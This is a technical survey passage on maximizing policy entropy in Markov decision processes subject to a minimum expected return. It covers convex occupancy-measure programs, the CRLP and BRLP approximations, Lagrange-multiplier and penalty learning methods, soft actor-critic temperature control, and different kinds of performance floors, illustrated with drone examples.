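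For routes through a network, Lebichot and colleagues note the same equivalence between fixing the relative entropy and weighting it by a temperature $T$. The exponential form then applies to complete paths:

$$P(\tau) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{-c(\tau)/T},$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the total cost of path $\tau$ and $P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ is its probability under the reference random walk. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the cheapest path, and very high ones bring back the reference walk. An agent can impose these probabilities only if it controls every step. Where the environment decides the next state at random, Lebichot and colleagues add constraints that hold those transition probabilities fixed.

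### The program for a Markov decision process

In an MDP, the agent's choice now affects which choices it faces later, so the designer cannot apply the one-step solution to each state separately. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$, here counted in expected visits, deals with this. Let $\alpha_j$ be the expected number of times the agent starts in state $j$. Up to a constant factor in the objective, Paruchuri and colleagues wrote the problem as

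$$\max_x \; -\sum_{s,a} x(s,a) \log \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(j,a) - \sum_{s,a} P(j|s,a)\, x(s,a) = \alpha_j \quad \text{for every state } j,$$

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) \ge E_{\min}, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The objective is the action entropy, also called the weighted entropy. The first constraint, conservation of flow, requires the number of visits to each state to equal the number of starts there plus the number of arrivals from all states, including itself. The second is the floor, and the third excludes negative visits. In a discounted problem, the arrivals are multiplied by $\gamma$. If the task never ends and the designer counts shares of time instead of visits, the right-hand side of the flow constraint is zero and the shares must add up to 1. Once a solver has found $x$, dividing its value for each state and action by the total for that state gives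 the policy.

The solution again has an exponential form, but the exponent also includes the consequences of an action. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive it for average reward. With a uniform reference policy, it is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto e^{\lambda A(s,a)}, \qquad A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s') - V(s).$$

$A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action. The value $V$ includes all the reward and entropy bonus the agent will collect later.

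In the two-state example, the drone surveys 10 square kilometres in any hour it spends over East, so staying and crossing earn the same immediate reward there. Their advantages still differ by 10, because staying puts the drone over East again in the next hour. The drone stays nine times as often as it crosses when $e^{10\lambda} = 9$, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.22 per square kilometre. Over West, the same $\lambda$ makes it cross nine times as often as it stays.

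### Whether the program is convex

Savas and colleagues proved that the maximization problem is convex. This means that its constraints define a convex set and its objective is concave, so the objective's value at the average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Any local maximum is therefore global, and a solver can approach it in polynomial time. Paruchuri and colleagues had believed that the entropy was neither convex nor concave in $x$, so they had no guarantee of finding even a local optimum.

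The constraints are all linear in the occupancy measure, so they keep the problem convex. If $x$ is the number of times the agent takes a particular action in a state and $y$ is its total visits to that state, the negative entropy is a sum of terms $x \log(x/y)$. Each term is jointly convex in $x$ and $y$, and $y$ is a sum of entries of the occupancy measure, so each term is also convex in the occupancy measure. The negative entropy is therefore convex, and the entropy is concave.

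An agent that tosses a hidden coin to choose between two plans shows why. An observer who sees only the states and actions is at least as uncertain about the next action as one who also sees the coin. The first observer's uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged occupancy measure, and the second's is the average of the two plans' entropies.

Suppose one plan visits a junction ten times and turns left nine times, which gives $10 \times 0.469 = 4.69$ bits. Another visits it twice and turns left once, which gives 2 bits. The two entropies average 3.35 bits. Averaging the counts instead gives six visits with five left turns, and an entropy of $6 \times 0.65 = 3.9$ bits.

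Savas and colleagues' argument for the 2006 program is narrower than necessary. They prove convexity for path entropy and then treat action entropy as the special case in which all transition probabilities are 0 or 1. (As the two-button example showed, the two entropies agree only if different actions also lead to different states.) This special case would not cover the patrol problems on which Paruchuri and colleagues tested their program, because those had random transitions. But the proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it covers these problems too if applied directly to $x(s,a)$.

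Neu and colleagues had proved the general result a year earlier. They showed that the gap between the negative entropy and any of its tangent planes is a weighted sum of relative entropies between two policies. Relative entropy is never negative, so the negative entropy never falls below its tangent planes and is therefore convex.

The problem is difficult partly because of the choice of variables. The probability of passing two junctions correctly is the product of two probabilities, so the return is not a concave function of the policy. The problem therefore looks non-convex until we rewrite it in terms of visits.

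By the same reasoning, path entropy and state-visitation entropy are concave, because the expected number of moves from one state to another and the share of time in each state are both linear in $x$.

It does not cover the additive entropy, which Paruchuri and colleagues proposed as an alternative. This is the plain sum of the entropies of the choices in each state, without weighting by visits:

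$$H_A = -\sum_s \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \pi(a|s).$$

Doubling all the visits to a state doubles its contribution to the weighted entropy, a property that *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls homogeneity of degree one. The additive entropy doesn't change because it lacks the factor for visits, and the proof fails without that factor.

The additive entropy is not concave, as a small example shows. On each flight, a drone either heads straight home or enters a side valley, where it turns left or right before going home. Under plan A it enters the valley on 2 per cent of flights and always turns left. Under plan B it enters on 0.02 per cent of flights and turns left or right with equal probability. The additive entropies are 0.14 and 1.00 bits, with an average of 0.57. If we average the two plans' visit frequencies, the drone enters the valley on about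 1 per cent of flights and turns left 99.5 per cent of the time, and the additive entropy is only 0.13 bits. Plan A accounts for nearly all the visits to the valley, so it almost entirely determines the averaged policy there.

The additive entropy is not convex either, because it is concave when the number of visits is fixed. The 2006 claim is therefore right about the additive entropy but wrong about the weighted one. The additive form is also poorly suited to exploration, because it gives random choices in a state the agent almost never visits as much weight as those in a state it visits all the time.

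For the weighted entropy, the problem is convex, so the trade-off curve is concave. The average of the best occupancy measures for two floors satisfies the flow constraint, its return is at least the average of the two floors, and its entropy is at least the average of the two entropies. Therefore, every floor below the maximum return has a solution that is also optimal for some multiplier and, if the floor has an effect, for some temperature.

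In the example of Zhang and colleagues, an entropy bonus drew the agent to the bad state. A floor would force the temperature down until the policy earned enough, but the bonus could produce the same policy if it were used at that lower temperature.

### Solving the program through the multiplier

One can hand the program to a general convex solver or search for the multiplier. In a discounted problem, the search starts from a trial value of $\lambda$ and solves

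$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\Big(\lambda r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s')\Big)$$

by substituting estimates of $V$ into the right-hand side until they stop changing. The policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. If the policy's return is below the floor, $\lambda$ must rise, and if it is above the floor, $\lambda$ can fall. Because the return never decreases as $\lambda$ rises, the search can halve the remaining interval each time. A designer who stops early should keep the higher end of the interval, where the policy meets the floor.

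In *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) analyse a more general problem with several constraints, in which the agent maximizes reward and entropy together. Setting that reward to zero and using the original reward in a single constraint gives the floor problem. They adjust the multipliers with an accelerated gradient method. After $T$ iterations, both the distance from the optimum and the violation of the constraints are at most proportional to $1/T$. They also discuss a faster rate for problems with a single constraint. Before the method converges, its policy may fall slightly below the floor.

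### Two fast approximations from 2006

The two approximations that Paruchuri and colleagues designed use only linear programs. Both start from a very random policy, usually the uniform one, and use a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 to control how much of its randomness they keep.

The first is CRLP, short for convex combination for randomization. It has four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary linear program for the greatest return $E^*$ and its occupancy measure $x^*$.
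2. Compute the occupancy measure $\bar{x}$ of the uniform policy and its return $\bar{E}$.
3. Set $\beta = (E^* - E_{\min})/(E^* - \bar{E})$.
4. Return the mixture $(1-\beta)x^* + \beta\bar{x}$ and read the policy from it.

Return is linear in occupancy, so the mixture's return is exactly $E_{\min}$. This is also the highest return of any occupancy measure with at least $\beta\bar{x}(s,a)$ visits to every state-action pair. Subtracting these compulsory visits leaves the original reward problem with every quantity multiplied by $1-\beta$, so its solution is $(1-\beta)x^*$.

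For the two-state drone, $E^*$ is 10 and $\bar{E}$ is 5, so a floor of 9 gives $\beta = 0.2$. The drone then spends 85 per cent of its hours staying over East and 5 per cent on each of the other three combinations. The entropy is 0.38 bits an hour, compared with 0.469 for the exact solution. CRLP falls short because it requires a minimum number of visits to every state. When the drone is over West, it stays or leaves with equal probability, and the hours it stays use up slack that could have allowed more crossings.

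BRLP, short for binary search for randomization, applies the minimum to the policy instead. For a given $\beta$ it maximizes return subject to the flow constraint and

$$x(s,a) \ge \beta\, \bar{\pi}(a|s) \sum_b x(s,b),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the uniform policy. The agent may now avoid a state altogether, but wherever it goes, it must take each action with at least $\beta$ times the uniform probability. The return no longer falls linearly with $\beta$, so no closed formula gives the right value.

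BRLP starts with $\beta = 1/2$ and solves the linear program. It raises $\beta$ if the return is above the floor and lowers it otherwise. Each round halves the range of possible values, and the search ends when the return is within a set tolerance of the floor. The final return may be below the floor, so a designer who needs a strict minimum should keep the last $\beta$ that met it.

For the two-state drone, BRLP also settles on $\beta = 0.2$, which gives exactly the 90/10 policy that maximizes entropy.

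BRLP does less well when the agent has many actions. Its constraint makes the policy act uniformly at random with probability $\beta$ and leaves the rest of the policy unrestricted. A linear-programming solver normally returns a corner of the feasible set, so the rest is deterministic. BRLP therefore finds the ε-greedy policy that is best once its random actions are taken into account, and it has the same weakness as ε-greedy. In the ten-action example with a floor of 0.9, it puts a probability of 0.8875 on one paying action and 0.0125 on each of the other nine, including the second action that pays 1. The entropy is 0.86 bits, about half of the possible 1.67. CRLP gives the same answer because the two constraints coincide when there is only one state.

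BRLP also works when the designer sets the minimum to zero in states known to need no randomness. CRLP does not apply in this case because the reference $\bar{x}$ no longer satisfies the flow constraint.

### How the approximations compared with the exact program

In one example, Paruchuri and colleagues compared the two constraints at equal values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the CRLP constraint gave a return of 26.29 and an entropy of 5.44, while the BRLP constraint gave 25.57 and 6.82. Part of the difference in entropy comes from BRLP's lower return. Interpolating between the reported CRLP results gives an entropy of about 5.95 at a return of 25.57, so BRLP's entropy is about 15 per cent higher at equal return.

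One CRLP return in that comparison looks wrong. The return should fall by the same amount each time $\beta$ rises by 0.2. It does so from 29.14 to 26.29 to 23.43, but the next value is 20.25 instead of the expected 20.57. The reported BRLP return at that point is exactly 20.57, so the two entries may have been swapped.

The main test used the ten simulated patrol problems mentioned earlier. Each action took the drone from its region to one of four others, and the transition probabilities and rewards were random. Paruchuri and colleagues ran four methods (CRLP, BRLP, and the nonlinear program with weighted entropy and with additive entropy) at floors from 50 to 100 per cent of the maximum return. They measured all four by weighted entropy, whose maximum averaged 8.89 over the ten problems.

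At a floor of 50 per cent, every method except CRLP reached this maximum. Averaged over all the floors, the program with the weighted entropy achieved the highest entropy, but it was only 10 per cent higher than BRLP's, and BRLP ran seven times as fast. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but lost about 18 per cent of the entropy. Paruchuri and colleagues preferred BRLP for these problems and recommended CRLP where time is critical.

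Half the reward was enough for full entropy, but that result owes more to the random rewards than to the nature of patrols. The curve becomes flat once the floor falls to the return of the maximum-entropy policy, which is 20 per cent of the best return in the ten-action example and 50 per cent for the two-state drone. In the example with the two constraints, extending the CRLP returns to $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ gives about 32 for the best policy and 17.7 for the uniform one, or 55 per cent of the best. On a patrol where one wrong turn ruins the flight, the curve would become flat at a much lower floor.

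The nonlinear programs also took longer to solve as the floor rose. Paruchuri and colleagues attributed this to the non-concave objective, but the weighted entropy is concave, so that cannot explain its slowdown. The solver may have slowed because some visit counts approached zero, where the slope of the logarithm grows without bound.

Savas and colleagues later ran the exact weighted-entropy program and BRLP on a random MDP with five actions and 200 states, which became 800 states after they encoded the task. With a modern convex solver, the exact program took at most 155 seconds and BRLP at most 92. These are the longest times on a single problem, so the comparison is only rough, but the exact program took less than twice as long, not seven times. For a known environment of this size, there is little reason to accept the approximations' lower entropy.

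## Learning the policy when the environment is unknown

Computing the exact solution requires the transition probabilities and the rewards, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have. The agent can only run a policy, measure its reward and randomness, and adjust it. Most learning methods still search for the right multiplier, but they update it together with the policy, using noisy measurements.

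### The multiplier loop

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, describe the usual loop for a limit on costs. A performance floor fits the same loop if we count reward as negative cost. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate its return $\hat J$ and its entropy.
2. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(E_{\min} - \hat J)\big)$.
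3. Improve the policy on the objective $H + \lambda J$.

If the policy's reward is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and reward counts for more. If the reward is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls and the policy becomes more random. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes.

The two-state drone example shows why the step size matters. If the drone finds the best policy for each multiplier exactly, its return is $10/(1+e^{-10\lambda})$, so a floor of 9 requires $\lambda \approx 0.22$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.05$, successive policies have returns of 5, 8.81, 8.91, 8.95 and 8.97. The return converges to 9, but every policy along the way falls below the floor. If $\lambda$ starts too high, the return approaches 9 from above.

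With $\eta = 0.3$ the drone never settles. After a few rounds its returns repeat a pattern close to 8.0, 9.9, 8.5 and 9.6. The average of these is 9, and this is no coincidence. Unless $\lambda$ hits zero, every update adds $\eta(E_{\min} - J_t)$ to it, so after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t = E_{\min} - \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average return over training approaches the floor, however much the returns of individual policies vary. A theorem about this average can therefore hold even if the drone's return is below the floor in every second round. The operator could store all the policies and pick one at random for each flight, but half of the flights would then use a policy whose return is too low.

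### Delayed correction

The loop can also respond far too late. Suppose the drone needs 100 rounds to find East and earns nothing until then. With $\eta = 0.05$, the multiplier rises by 0.45 a round and reaches 45. Once the drone finds East, it can exceed the floor by at most 1, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.05 a round and takes about 900 rounds to return to 0.22. For nearly all of that time the drone behaves almost deterministically, although the floor would allow 0.469 bits an hour. A cap on the multiplier shortens the delay, but if the cap is too low the agent can never meet the floor.

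Old measurements have a similar effect. Keswani and colleagues update their multiplier from a window of recent episodes, which reduces noise, but the older episodes come from earlier policies. If the update uses a return from five rounds earlier, the drone's return swings above and below the floor without settling, even with the step size of 0.05.

Some methods also correct for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as a PID controller does. The benchmark results of Keswani and colleagues suggest that these corrections don't reliably fix the problem. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, two standard algorithms with the plain loop ended at costs of 13.7 and 23.9. With PID corrections, the same two ended at 4.6 and 40.5. These are baselines in a paper that promotes another method, so they may not have been tuned as well as possible, but they show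 how far from the limit a multiplier method can finish.

### Fixing the entropy instead of the return

The best-known use of an automatic multiplier in this field reverses the problem. Soft actor-critic originally had a fixed temperature, and Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, found that a badly chosen one could drastically reduce performance, because the right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. They therefore let the designer choose a minimum entropy and made the algorithm find the temperature. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes the problem as

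$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_t(a_t|s_t)\big] \ge H_0 \;\text{ for every } t.$$

The constraint is on entropy, and nothing prevents the return from falling below a given level.

The algorithm trains a network called the critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the reward and entropy bonus that will follow an action. It then moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Finally, it raises $\alpha$ if the entropy is below the target and lowers it if the entropy is above. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) also describes this rule. The procedure is the same as the multiplier loop, but with reward and entropy exchanged.

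The default entropy target is minus one nat for each dimension of the action. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, because a uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1. Minus one nat corresponds to a width of 0.37, or 18 per cent of the range if actions lie between −1 and 1.

An entropy target solves the problem of the drone in the fog, because the temperature falls in proportion to the yields and the drone chooses among its three routes as before. But suppose only the second route becomes useless, so the routes survey 10, 0 and 0 square kilometres. To keep its entropy at 1.25 bits, the drone can choose the first route only two-thirds of the time, and the average area it surveys falls to 6.7 square kilometres. With a floor of 9 square kilometres instead, it would choose that route 90 per cent of the time,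 and its entropy would fall to 0.57 bits.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy converges to the best policy in the chosen class. The proof assumes a constant temperature, finitely many actions and exact calculation for every state, so it doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and a changing temperature. The evidence that the entropy stays near its target comes from experiments.

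Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, object that a fixed target for randomness can be too low at the start of training and too high for precise control at the end. They instead set a minimum that falls as performance improves. If $g$ is the agent's return as a fraction of the best return, the standard deviation of its actions must be at least $\sigma_0(1-g)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the initial minimum. At 90 per cent of the best return, the minimum is a tenth of $\sigma_0$.

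The program guarantees this constraint by resetting the standard deviation whenever it is too small. But the constraint works in the opposite direction to a performance floor, and it sets no lower limit on the return. With a floor, an agent that performs well can give up some return to act more randomly. Yan and colleagues instead require randomness from an agent that performs badly, so that it doesn't settle on a poor solution, and let it become deterministic as it improves.

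### Constraining the entropy of the whole trajectory

*Mind Your Entropy* criticizes two features of soft actor-critic. The critic combines reward and entropy in one number, weighted by the temperature, so each change of temperature also changes the quantity that the critic has to estimate. And the temperature responds only to the entropy of the current step. The 2025 method therefore trains separate critics for future reward and future entropy, leaves the temperature out of both, and adjusts the temperature to satisfy

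$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big] = H_{\text{budget}}.$$

The objective still contains an entropy bonus, but the constraint fixes the total entropy, so the bonus is constant and the agent in effect maximizes return. The sum on the left weights the entropy in each state by the discounted number of visits, so it is a discounted version of the action entropy used by Paruchuri and colleagues. The designer therefore picks a point on the same trade-off curve as with a performance floor, but specifies its entropy instead of its return.

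The practical algorithm is closer to soft actor-critic than it first seems. A separate constraint for each time step would need its own temperature, but the practical algorithm has only one temperature. Even with one temperature, a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$ is close to deterministic in states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward, such as the narrow valley on the patrol. Once training has settled, an ideal version of either algorithm maximizes reward plus a multiple of entropy. The two algorithms differ in which average of the entropy has to match the target and in how stable training is before it settles.

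The method, DSAC-E, matched or beat seven other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, it scored 12,542, compared with 10,829 for DSAC-T, the algorithm it extends, and 9,336 for soft actor-critic. A lower entropy target accounted for 626 points of the 1,713-point gain over DSAC-T, the separate critics for 331, and the trajectory constraint for 756.

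The target for the humanoid was 20 times the default, or −20 nats per action dimension. Since the default is negative, this means much less randomness. A normal distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation below one billionth, so the target, taken literally, requires an almost deterministic policy. *Mind Your Entropy* explains that it uses this target because overly random actions make the robot fall. The humanoid result is thus evidence that it helps to control randomness better, but not that it helps to explore more.

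The paper also proves an upper bound on the return. The bound rises as the entropy budget shrinks, but the return itself may not. A second proof shows that the entropy critic converges. Neither proof establishes that the policy meets the entropy constraint, so the evidence for that must again come from the experiments.

### Turning the entropy gradient into a reward

State-visitation entropy has no fixed reward that a critic could estimate, so *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* changes the reward each round, using a rule from the Frank-Wolfe method. The method repeatedly maximizes the tangent plane of a concave function at the current point, then moves a small distance towards the result.

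The tangent plane is linear in the share of time $d(s)$ spent in each state, so maximizing it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The reward for each state is the derivative of the entropy:

$$r(s) = \frac{\partial H}{\partial d(s)} = -\ln d(s) - 1.$$

Suppose the two-state drone has so far spent 90 per cent of its time over East. Leaving out the constant, the reward is 0.11 for East and 2.30 for West, so the best policy flies to West and stays there. Used alone, that policy would have almost no visitation entropy, and the best policy for the next reward would fly back to East and stay there. Giving each new policy only a small weight in the mixture prevents this. With a weight of 0.1, the share of time over East goes from 90 to 81 to 73 per cent, falls below half after six rounds, and then stays close to half.

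The reward for a state that the agent has never visited would be infinite, so the algorithm adds a small constant inside the logarithm. By the main theorem, the entropy of the mixture comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, provided that the agent can solve each planning problem and estimate its visits accurately enough. Because of the added constant, the number of rounds depends on the number of states for entropy, though not for smooth objectives. With 100 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ nats, the worst-case bound is about 25 million rounds, which is useful for proving convergence but not for predicting training time.

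The theorem has no constraint on reward, but one could add a reward floor to every planning problem. If each policy in the mixture meets the floor, the mixture also meets it on average, because return is linear in occupancy.

Each round also requires new data from the current policy to estimate its visits. Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this for deterministic environments. They start from a matrix that combines the transition probabilities, a reference policy and the rewards. Two of its eigenvectors, multiplied entry by entry, give the share of time that the optimal policy spends on each state and action. The reward and these shares depend on each other, so the algorithm updates an eigenvector repeatedly until they are consistent. They prove that this converges, but they supply the transition matrix in their grid-world tests. An agent in an unknown environment would first have to learn that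 matrix, including which states lead into each state.

They also suggest using the best policy for some task as the reference, so that the agent explores while staying close to that policy. This discourages large losses of reward but sets no minimum reward.

### Nearest neighbours and a limit on costs

In a large or continuous space, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so visit counts are useless for estimating entropy. A common substitute is to use the distances between visited states. For each of $N$ visited states, let $V$ be the volume of the ball centred on that state that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The density of visits there is roughly $k/(NV)$, so the average of $\log_2(NV/k)$ over all the states, up to a small correction, estimates the entropy. If all the distances in a plane double, each $V$ quadruples and the estimate rises by 2 bits. The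 estimate is only as meaningful as the distance measure. For example, two camera images may differ in thousands of pixels because a cloud has moved.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, combine this estimate with a limit on costs. Their method, Constrained Entropy Maximization, is meant for an agent that explores before anyone has given it a task. It solves

$$\max_\pi \; H(\rho_T^\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

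where $\rho_T^\pi$ is the distribution of states averaged over an episode of $T$ steps, $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. The costs are not discounted, since an electric vehicle can't discount the charge it takes from its battery.

In each round, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, then raises the multiplier if their average cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it otherwise. It then improves the policy on entropy minus weighted cost, and stops before the distribution of states has moved too far from the one that produced the data. Yang and Spaan use discounted costs for the policy updates because the undiscounted total is too noisy over long episodes, but they still update the multiplier with undiscounted costs. They argue that discounting leaves the solution unchanged if the discounted and undiscounted totals rise and fall together, which is approximately true when episodes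 are much longer than the discounting horizon.

Their convergence result allows for imperfect policy updates. If each update comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, the multiplier ends within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of its optimal value. This bound requires the problem to be strongly convex, which the entropy doesn't always ensure, but an added term can. A nearly correct multiplier doesn't guarantee that the final policy respects the limit, let alone the policies used during training. Yang and Spaan report that, in five simulated environments, the agent learned to explore safely and its policy later made learning a task safer and faster.

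The constraint here is on cost. Defining cost as negative reward would turn the constraint into a performance floor, but this work assumes that the agent has no task and therefore no reward to protect.

### A penalty instead of a multiplier

The penalty method of April 2026 has no multiplier to adjust. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximize the entropy of the state-action pairs that the agent visits, which equals the state-visitation entropy plus the average action entropy. They subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation. For a performance floor the objective would be

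$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) - \beta\,\big[\max(0,\; E_{\min} - J(\pi))\big]^2.$$

As in the Frank-Wolfe method, the derivatives serve as rewards. The derivative of the penalty adds the task reward, weighted by $2\beta$ times the current shortfall. This weight replaces the multiplier, but it drops to zero as soon as the policy meets the floor, so 100 rounds below the floor cannot build up a weight that takes another 900 rounds to return to zero.

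The penalty leaves the return permanently slightly below the floor, because it acts only when there is a shortfall. For the two-state drone with action entropy and a floor of 9, the return would settle at 8.90 for $\beta = 1$ and 8.99 for $\beta = 10$. A designer can compensate by setting the floor slightly higher than the return required.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the last policy of the training run is within $\varepsilon$ of the greatest possible entropy and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. An earlier multiplier method by Ying and colleagues (2025) had guarantees only for averages over the run. Such guarantees allow violations in some rounds to cancel against slack in others, and averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't generally produce a network that behaves like their average.

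The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and a policy that depends smoothly on its parameters. A small change in the occupancy measure must also correspond to a small change in the parameters, so that progress in the convex space of occupancy measures carries over to the policy. Finally, the constrained problem must have the same optimal value as its Lagrangian version. For a linear constraint such as a performance floor, this holds whenever some policy meets the floor.

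The condition linking visits to parameters is the most restrictive. Wolf and colleagues verify it for policies that have separate parameters for each state and action, in problems where the agent can start in any state. Yang and Spaan consider maximizing state entropy meaningless in such problems, since the agent gets wide coverage from its starting positions alone. For a large neural network, the condition is an unchecked assumption. The number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data by 64. Wolf and colleagues expect that this can be improved.

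They compared their method with the 2025 multiplier method in a grid world with a safety limit and on a cart-pole, a cart that must swing a pole upright by moving back and forth. On the cart-pole, the constraint kept the cart near the centre of its track, which makes the swing harder. They then counted how many policies from the end of training met each criterion.

| Criterion | Penalty method | Multiplier method |
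|---|---|---|
| Grid world: violation of at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart-pole: violation of at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Cart-pole: pole upright for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

The multiplier method oscillated around the limit in the grid world, much like the drone with too large a step. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment would have given about an even chance of a policy that broke the limit. With the penalty method, a larger $\beta$ reduced violations and hardly affected the final entropy, but it slowed training. The grid world took 2,200 rounds at $\beta = 0.005$ and 10,000 at $\beta = 100$.

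The theorem doesn't cover the cart-pole, which has continuous states and actions, so the cart-pole result is only an observation from five runs. Wolf and colleagues constrained costs and position in these experiments, and the distance from a reference policy in another test. They did not test a performance floor, although it satisfies the conditions on the constraint.

### Exploration bonuses that must not cost reward

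Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, put the constraint on task reward itself, and set the floor as high as it can go. Their agent receives a bonus for visiting novel states in addition to the task reward. Such bonuses help when rewards are rare, but where rewards are easy to find they distract the agent. Chen and colleagues therefore maximize the sum of reward and bonus on the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy:

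$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi').$$

With zero slack, the bonus can only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. It is meant to help the agent during training, not to keep the final policy varied.

The maximum on the right isn't known in advance, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The multiplier on task reward rises when the policy with the bonus earns less than this second policy and falls when it earns more. In a game where the second policy finds no reward, the standard is zero and doesn't restrict the bonus.

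Running both policies would double the data needed, so EIPO estimates the return of one from episodes of the other, assuming the two behave similarly. Chen and colleagues found that switching between the policies after every update reduced performance, probably because neither had enough time to improve. They therefore train one until it stops improving before switching to the other, and change the multiplier only once per cycle.

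Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games in 2022, using random network distillation, a bonus that is high where a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network. Training with the bonus did much better than training on the game score alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, but much worse in *James Bond*. EIPO matched the better of the two in both games. They report that the same pattern held across the full set, and that EIPO beat all the baselines in some games.

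These results show that a constraint on reward can replace tuning the bonus size for each game, but not that the policies met the constraint, since the true maximum remained unknown. Chen and colleagues only require the policy to match the reward of a second learned policy, and they enforce this using an estimate of the difference between the two. If both policies get stuck at the same poor score, the algorithm detects no violation.

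## What the floor guarantees, and keeping it while the agent learns

The floor $J(\pi) \ge E_{\min}$ sets a minimum for the average over many runs of one policy. It doesn't limit how badly a single run can go, and it doesn't apply to the policies the agent tries before it has learned a good one. An operator who asks for at least 90 per cent may care about single runs or about performance during learning, and each needs a different condition.

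### Five kinds of floor

Suppose one policy returns 10 on every run and another always returns 0. Before each run, the agent picks the first policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks the second. The average return is 8, so the mixture meets a floor of 8 on the average return, but about one run in five returns 0.

The table shows five kinds of floor applied to this mixture. $G$ is the return of a single run, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $k$. The baseline $\pi_b$, a known reference policy, returns 10.

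| Kind of floor | Condition | Result for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | $J(\pi) \ge 8$ | Met exactly |
| Probability of completing a task | $P(\text{task completed}) \ge p$ | Met up to $p = 0.8$, if only the runs that return 10 complete the task |
| Probability that one run reaches a threshold | $P(G \ge 8) \ge p$ | Met up to $p = 0.8$ |
| Cumulative return against a baseline | $\sum_{k \le t} J(\pi_k) \ge 0.8\, t\, J(\pi_b)$ for every $t$ | Met on average, but the rewards actually received fall short after the first run with probability 0.2 |
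| Return in every episode | $J(\pi_k) \ge 8$ for every $k$ | Met if the random choice counts as part of the policy, but not by the policy it selects in one run out of five |

Savas and colleagues set a floor on the probability of completing a task. If the agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, its average return equals this probability, so a floor on average return covers this case.

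An average floor says something about single runs when returns have a maximum. If no run can return more than $R$ and the average is at least $E$, then for any $c$ below $E$

$$P(G \ge c) \ge \frac{E - c}{R - c}.$$

If the maximum return is 10 and the average is 8, at least 60 per cent of runs return 5 or more. The bound falls to zero as the threshold $c$ approaches the average. For example, a policy that returns 7.9 on 20 runs out of 21 and 10 on the other also averages 8, but it reaches 8 on only one run in 21.

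The timing of the randomization also matters. Under the 90/10 policy, the two-state drone is over East with probability 0.9 in each hour, independently of the other hours. On a 100-hour flight it surveys 900 square kilometres on average, and at least 800 on 99.9 per cent of flights. A drone that chooses randomly once at take-off, and spends the whole flight over East with probability 0.9 or over West with probability 0.1, has the same average but surveys nothing on one flight in ten. Its path entropy is only 0.469 bits for the whole flight, compared with 46.9 bits for the drone that randomizes every hour. In this example, maximizing entropy therefore also makes individual flights more reliable.

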